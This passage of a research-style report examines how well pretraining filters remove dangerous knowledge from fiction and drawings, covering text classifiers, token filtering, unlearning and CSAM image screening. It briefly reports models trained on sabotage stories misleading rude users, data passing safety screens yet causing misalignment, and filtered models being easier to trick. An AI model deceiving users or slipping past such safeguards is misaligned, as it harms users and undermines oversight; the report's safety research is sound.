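Programs that compare documents tend to match them more by subject than by form. When Wettig and colleagues had a program sort web pages into 24 groups by similarity, the groups matched the pages' topics much better than their formats (0.46 against 0.13, where 0 means no relation). A filter that works similarly might well group a medical thriller with medical articles.

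Two features of the *Deep Ignorance* filter make it stricter with novels than with short documents. The program counts terms without adjusting for length, so a 400-page book has many more chances to contain two of them than a one-page article. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one technical passage could be enough to remove an entire novel.

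A comparable keyword list for atomic weapons would probably have caught "Deadline", because the story explains uranium-235. A list built from locksmiths' papers would contain terms like "shear line", so it would miss a passage in which a burglar feels something small give way inside the lock.

As noted earlier, a model may struggle to connect such plain wording with technical knowledge, so the stories this filter misses may often be the least useful ones. But an author can describe a complete procedure in everyday words, and the filter would never send that story to the classifier.

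The classifier might miss some stories too. About 90 percent of its examples of risky text were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that it would perform poorly on other kinds of document, so they had a model rewrite each risky paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, but not as a story. The remaining examples were web pages that another model had labelled as risky, and these could have included some fiction.

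In the researchers' tests, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the risky documents. This figure can't be applied to novels, or even to web pages in general. The keyword list had already flagged all the ordinary web pages in the test, so the test could not measure how many risky pages the list misses. The researchers did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

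They published twelve documents that the weak filter removed, two from each of six sources. None is fiction. The documents include medical papers, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. But only two of the twelve came from general web pages, the one source likely to contain many stories, so the absence of fiction is very weak evidence about whether the filter removes it.

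The low biology scores are more informative. If any stories about epidemics remained in the data, the models did not learn enough from them to answer many of the questions. This is weak evidence that leftover fiction cannot replace removed papers, since nobody knows how many such stories there were. The main training data came from a web collection whose makers had already selected pages for quality, and the late-stage data added papers, encyclopedia articles and exercises, but no collection of novels. The questions also tested the kind of facts found in scientific papers, which a novelist would have little reason to include.

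Fiction with errors in it isn't necessarily safe to leave in the training data. In another experiment, the researchers tried to suppress the real knowledge further by fine-tuning the filtered models on papers that Claude had rewritten to be wrong, but this often raised the models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A thriller full of mistakes might also raise a model's test scores, whether or not it taught the model anything usable.

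### Anthropic's filter and its test documents

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested a filter at Anthropic that removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A classifier scored every document, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. The model's accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. The model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

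The drop is smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two results are hard to compare. The models, subjects and thresholds all differed, and Anthropic's unfiltered model scored much closer to chance.

The study's comparison of classifiers is its most useful part for the question of fiction. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmful and harmless science questions and used the answers as test material. A version of Claude with written instructions about what to flag scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

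Chen and colleagues then filtered the data with both classifiers in turn, but the model trained on the result scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the real training documents differed too much from the test answers. A novel differs from those answers even more than most web pages do, so a classifier's high score on them is little reason to trust it with fiction.

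They also read a sample of the flagged documents and found that the classifier had flagged them correctly. This checks for wrongly removed text, but finding missed stories would require reading documents that the filter kept.

Whether a filter removes a document can depend heavily on how it treats length. Another of their methods scored each document by how densely the names of dangerous things occurred in it. By that measure, a long novel with one page of accurate chemistry would look almost harmless, although the *Deep Ignorance* filter might remove the whole book because of that page.

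### Removing passages instead of books

Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens, so a developer could cut one technical passage and keep the rest of the novel. Token filtering hindered their largest model's learning of medicine far more than removing whole documents did.

They first labelled a sample of text using the internal activity of an existing model. They marked a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two features connected with medicine. They then extended the label to neighbouring words that activated any of those features, to cover whole phrases like "insert the catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels across the full training set. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each word, which is necessary to distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer.

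The researchers tried two ways of filtering the marked words. In one, the model could still read a marked word but did not learn to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaced the word. In a burglary scene, the second method would keep the burglar's nervousness and the creaking stairs but blank out the words describing how he works on the lock.

The second method generally had the stronger effect. Models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They correctly answered questions ordinary people ask about their health at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model did. The models lost a little ability in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

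The filtered knowledge was also harder to restore. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the filtered model needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge after training. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only about 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with pretraining steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. Its 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model trained with filtering alone.

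Rathi and Radford's classifier was trained on more text from books than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roughly a tenth of its training documents came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books, including many novels. But they trained their language models on filtered educational web pages, so they did not measure how well the classifier finds technical passages in fiction. When they prepared the unlearned model for comparison, they used Project Gutenberg as the example of content the model should keep. That is reasonable for medicine, but it shows how easily researchers can treat books as harmless because of their source.

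The classifier could also miss useful information that a novelist puts in ordinary words. It can mark "insert the catheter" because "catheter" is a medical term, but "He pushed until he felt it give" has no such word, even if it is the most useful sentence in the scene. The researchers note that some text may improve a dangerous ability without looking related to it, and their classifier is designed to detect only related text.

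When the researchers randomly changed some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text can compensate, especially for larger models, but the models then lose more of their other knowledge. For fiction, that would mean cutting many harmless scenes to be sure of catching the few with a working method.

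### Counting the documents that remain

As an invented example, suppose a training set contains 100,000 documents about a dangerous subject, 90 percent instructional and 10 percent fictional. A filter catches 95 percent of the instructional documents and 20 percent of the fictional ones.

| | Before filtering | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | 90,000 | 85,500 | 4,500 |
| Fictional | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
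| Total | 100,000 | 87,500 | 12,500 |

Fiction has gone from 10 percent of the documents to 64 percent. This makes it look like the main remaining problem, but the count treats a manual and a short story as equally informative. If an instructional document has on average r times as much usable detail as a fictional one, then fiction's share of the remaining detail is:

8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 4,500 × r)

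The next table also includes a better filter, which catches 99.9 percent of the instructional documents and leaves only 90 of them.

| Detail in an instructional document, compared with a fictional one | Fiction's share of remaining detail, 95% filter | Fiction's share of remaining detail, 99.9% filter |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 64% | 99% |
| 10 times as much | 15% | 90% |
| 100 times as much | 2% | 47% |

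A developer who believes that manuals are 100 times as detailed as novels should ignore the novels when using the first filter and look for the manuals it missed. With the second filter, the developer would gain nearly as much from looking at the novels as from looking for missed manuals. Fiction therefore matters more as filters for instructional text improve.

How much the novels add depends on more than how detailed they are. If the 4,500 remaining manuals include one complete procedure, the novels may add only repetition. That could still matter, since eight thousand stories that agree about a step could teach it more reliably than a single manual that states it once. If all the manuals are gone, the result depends on whether the novelists all left out the same steps.

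In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to prevent them from learning Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. In a second experiment, they removed Wikipedia's biology articles. The model learned less biology if they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so those articles must have contained some biology.

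One proposed method doesn't depend on finding every document. During training, documents labelled as Spanish can change only a small, reserved part of the model, which the researchers delete at the end. Unlabelled Spanish stories mostly affected the same part. In one run, the model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from about 965,000.

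Whether this method would work for novels depends on how a model stores what it reads. If it processes a burglary scene and a lock manual with the same parts, as the content answer implies, labelling the manuals should also capture most of what it learns about locks from the novels. If it stores fiction separately, as the source answer implies, the knowledge from novels would survive the deletion. The method made training on other subjects take about 5 percent more computing, and Shilov and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 254 million parameters.

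### What filtering fiction would cost

Filtering out every novel that mentions a dangerous subject would remove a lot of literature, including most war novels, crime fiction and stories about epidemics. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that the damage to a model's general abilities might be small. When filters removed more than 8 percent of the training documents, the models still did about as well on most tests, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

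In one of those tests, LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of passages from novels. The strong filter left the score almost unchanged at 47 percent, and the weak filter raised it to 54 percent. But the score also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained models on unrelated multiple-choice questions, so it isn't a very reliable measure of how well a model understands fiction. None of the tests measured whether a model could discuss a particular book or write a convincing hospital scene.

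Many of the removed documents would be harmless. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests that included web pages, only 44 percent of the documents flagged by the keyword list were risky. The classifier reduces these errors, but it still removed a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. Losing one such page hardly matters, but removing a whole novel because of one paragraph wastes more text, and filtering by passage would avoid much of that waste.

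Filters can also remove mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a widely used list of offensive words on web text and found that it removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women but 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. They did not test novels. Fiction contains a lot of swearing, sex and violence, so a filter for offensive language could easily remove stories with no technical content.

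Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which removing toxic text from pretraining made models worse at identifying it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. One of the two, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), graded training text on five levels of risk to avoid removing too much informative material.

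O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for dispositions. A model needs no special information to be rude or agree to a harmful request. Stories seem especially useful for learning to recognise harm because they often show who gets hurt and why, so removing them to prevent an unwanted disposition could backfire. Adding examples of good behaviour worked better in the experiments described earlier.

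A filter for dangerous subjects would miss many stories that affect behaviour. The sabotage stories that taught GPT-4.1 to mislead rude users were about ordinary matters such as planning a trip. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

Removing a technical subject from a model's training data may not make the model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering others. The model whose training data had medical words removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

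The researchers think the first model could learn when to refuse just by detecting unfamiliar words. It was worse than an unfiltered model at distinguishing branches of medicine, which fits this explanation. If novels on the subject stayed in the training data, the words would be more familiar, and learning when to refuse might be harder.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could help censors, points out that text filters can also suppress any information their operator dislikes. A tool that cuts passages about explosives from novels could also cut passages about a massacre that a government denies. Because developers reuse public datasets, some could unknowingly train models on the censored text.

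Developers can avoid some of these drawbacks by labeling dangerous passages instead of deleting them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse without it. The developer's software inserts the marker, and a user who types it into a prompt still gets a refusal. Applied to fiction, this method would keep the novels in the training data, but the model would also keep whatever it had learned from them. The protection would depend on nobody finding a way around the marker, which is hard to guarantee once anyone can download and alter the model.

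## Image filters: realistic and drawn material

Developers of image generators face a choice about drawings similar to the one language model developers face about novels. They can remove only photographs of a subject from the training data, or also remove paintings, cartoons and sculptures of it. The main policy case is child protection, where developers want to prevent a generator from producing child sexual abuse material, meaning sexually explicit images of anyone under 18.

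### How developers screen pictures

The simplest method compares each file with a database of known illegal images. NIST, the US standards agency, describes two versions in a November 2024 report on synthetic content. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Even a slight change to the file produces a completely different code, so this method finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays about the same when someone compresses or brightens a picture, so it also finds near copies, with occasional false matches. Neither version can find a picture that nobody has reported before, including any new drawing.

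To find new pictures, developers search the captions or run a classifier on the images. Captions often leave out what a picture shows, and simple text searches can match letters inside unrelated words. For example, a search for "brat" will flag every caption that contains "celebration". Many image classifiers detect children by finding faces and estimating ages, so they can fail when a face is hidden or drawn.

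Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, tested both approaches on about 10,000 ordinary web pictures of people, including cartoons and statues. Two of the researchers labelled every picture by the person's apparent age and disagreed on only 63. A language model that read the captions found 45.9 percent of the pictures with children, and a commercial face-age tool found 64.1 percent. At least one of the two methods found 75.3 percent. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 81 percent, so they tended to miss the same pictures.

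In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 methods of detecting children on the same pictures. The best method found 93.9 percent of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35 percent of those without. When they ran it on a full set of 2.3 million pictures, it removed 27.2 percent. They estimated that only about 7 percent of the set showed children, so roughly three quarters of the removed pictures did not. The filter still left about 9,800 pictures of children in the data.

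### Do classifiers miss drawings?

These detection rates combine photographs with drawings, so they don't measure how much worse the methods do on drawings. Kireev and colleagues cite a study of 980 children's book illustrations in which age estimators trained on human faces did worse on drawn ones. This is expected because illustrators may draw an adult with huge eyes or a child without a nose.

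Nudity classifiers differ in which image styles they handle poorly. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), two moderation models, from OpenAI and Meta, detected nudity better in cartoons than in photographs. A classifier's weak spots probably depend on its training images, so developers have to measure its accuracy in each style.

Classifiers also flag a lot of lawful art. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three public classifiers on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images. The table shows how many each classifier flagged as unsafe.

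| Classifier | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornographic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed over a quarter of the pornography, so it seems more lenient rather than better at telling art from pornography. All three classifiers flagged the contemporary works more often than the WikiArt nudes. Two thirds of the contemporary works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, which may partly explain this, although the two collections differ in other ways. The classifiers also disagreed, and only five of the 143 contemporary works were flagged by all three.

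### Keeping two kinds of picture apart

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is the main set of industry guidelines. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children, wrote it with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid sources known to contain abusive material, search their data for it, and remove and report what they find. Thorn says eleven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have publicly committed to the principles. In October 2025, Thorn reported on the first year's progress.

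The guidelines go further for open-source models. Because a model may combine subjects it learned separately, they advise developers to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, even if every picture in it is legal. Thorn cites Okawa and colleagues' experiments on coloured shapes and acknowledges that researchers are still working out when models can combine subjects this way. NIST gives the same warning and adds that this possibility makes it hard to write rules for people who label pictures, because an innocent picture could still contribute to a harmful one.

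Neither document gives clear guidance on drawings. The heading of Thorn's advice refers to "depictions/representations of children", which could include drawings, but the text below it mentions only images and videos. NIST's section on abusive images doesn't discuss drawn material.

Creţu and colleagues define a child as any depiction of a person under 18, including paintings and digital art, because a model might learn a child's shape from a sculpture and realistic surfaces from other pictures. A developer who separates only the photographs assumes that a model can combine two subjects but can't carry one of them from drawings into photographs. The evidence on image models gives little reason to be confident that models can't make that transfer.

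Creţu and colleagues also tested filtering, using a harmless substitute for abusive images. They concluded that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps control of its model, and none when anyone can download and alter it. This is less encouraging than Okawa and colleagues' suggestion that a filter might work even if it misses some pictures. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting related harmless subjects, such as playgrounds. Thorn lists this kind of loss as a drawback of its own advice, along with the risk that automated tools will detect abuse of some groups of children less often than others.

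### Removing a subject after training

A developer can also try to remove a subject from a trained model. Most methods fine-tune the model until a prompt for the unwanted subject produces something else. If the model stores the subject separately in each style, removing it from photographs could leave it intact in cartoons, or vice versa.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless objects in *UnlearnCanvas*. They converted photographs of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and jellyfish, into 60 artistic styles each. They trained an image generator on the results, then used nine methods to remove one object or style at a time. A separate classifier checked what the generator still drew. The table shows four of the methods used to remove objects.

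| Method | Removed object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Styles still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SEOT | 23.3% | 95.6% | 82.7% |

The two methods that removed objects most reliably did a lot of damage to everything else. SalUn looks much better, but the classifier may have missed some of the harm, because it might still recognise a badly drawn Monet as a Monet. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) shows examples in which SalUn failed to remove jellyfish completely and visibly degraded the Monet, cartoon and pop art styles.

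Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove an object in only one style, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, while keeping dogs in other styles. Depending on the method, the generator still drew the object correctly in other styles 6 to 71 percent of the time. The four methods that best removed the chosen combination all kept the object in other styles less than 27 percent of the time. ESD kept it 15 percent of the time, while 84 percent of prompts with neither the object nor the style still worked. The damage therefore mostly affected prompts that shared the target's object or style.

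This fits the content answer, in which a model uses much of the same knowledge to draw a dog in any style. But every prompt for a dog also contains the word "dog", so a removal method may have broken the link between the word and the picture without changing what the model knows about dogs. Two other results from the same study support this second explanation. Every method's success rate fell below 60 percent on prompts designed to bring the removed subject back, and when the researchers removed several styles in a row, some of the earlier ones began to return.

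Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, argue that methods built around a single keyword are too narrow because a model learns each subject in many contexts. They train the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted subject:

new model's output for (context + subject) → old model's output for (context + substitute)

Because the context is the same on both sides, the model learns to change only the subject. When five objects were removed, adding this method to ESD raised the success rate from 89.1 to 95.4 percent and the share of other objects that survived from 47.0 to 73.0 percent. The main tests varied what surrounded the object, such as actions and backgrounds, rather than the style. The same reasoning suggests that a developer who wants to remove a subject in every style should include both drawings and photographs in the removal training.

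These experiments can't show whether a model would have learned the subject from drawings alone. Zhang and colleagues' generator had been trained on every object in every style, and each stylised picture kept the outlines of a real photograph.

### What the law distinguishes

Many legal systems treat photographs and drawings differently. In the United States, the federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from images of a real child, but the test for these images excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, covers those, mainly when they are obscene, even if the child doesn't exist.

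The difference largely reflects the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, which struck down a broader ban on virtual images. The Court held that the justification for banning child pornography regardless of its artistic value had been the abuse of real children in making it. NIST notes it is still unclear how existing reporting practices apply to some fully synthetic images, such as those showing a young person of uncertain age.

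In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, including computer-made ones. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess certain other images, including drawings. These must be pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, so indecency alone is not enough.

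There are good reasons to treat realistic and drawn material differently. A photograph may record a crime against a child whom the police still need to find, and realistic synthetic images make that search harder. A drawing usually has no such victim, and a broad ban on drawings could affect serious art and literature.

None of this depends on what a model learns. A lawful cartoon of a family at dinner may still show a generator what children look like, while an unlawful drawing may be too crude to improve a model's ability to produce realistic pictures. Developers have to remove unlawful drawings regardless of the technical evidence. For lawful drawings, they have to decide whether the possible reduction in risk is worth losing the training data.

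### Whether to filter every style

The case for filtering every style of image is strongest when the possible harm is severe and the developer plans to release the model's weights. A model may be able to learn from drawings, most likely detailed paintings, what it never saw in photographs. If so, filtering only photographs leaves a problem that nobody can fix after release.

What the generator loses depends on which of the two kinds of picture the developer removes. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". But children appear in family scenes, school materials and picture books, so a general-purpose generator without them would be much less useful. Removing adult sexual content in all styles would avoid that loss, but the error rates for nudity classifiers suggest that it would also remove 7 to 36 percent of the nudes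 in a collection like WikiArt.

Removing a painting from a training set does less harm than censoring it online, because people can still see it. But the model would learn less about art history, and the loss would be uneven. On WikiArt, the classifiers wrongly flagged works from before the twentieth century more often than later ones, and two of the three flagged female nudes more often than male ones. People could review doubtful cases, but a dataset of billions of pictures would contain far too many to check.

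The most serious objection is that nobody knows how much protection the extra filtering would provide. Researchers could measure this by adding a second model to the saxophone test described earlier, trained without photographs or drawings of saxophones. There would be much less reason to remove lawful drawings if the model trained with drawings did no better than the one trained without them. If it did much better, filtering only photographs would be hard to defend for dangerous subjects.
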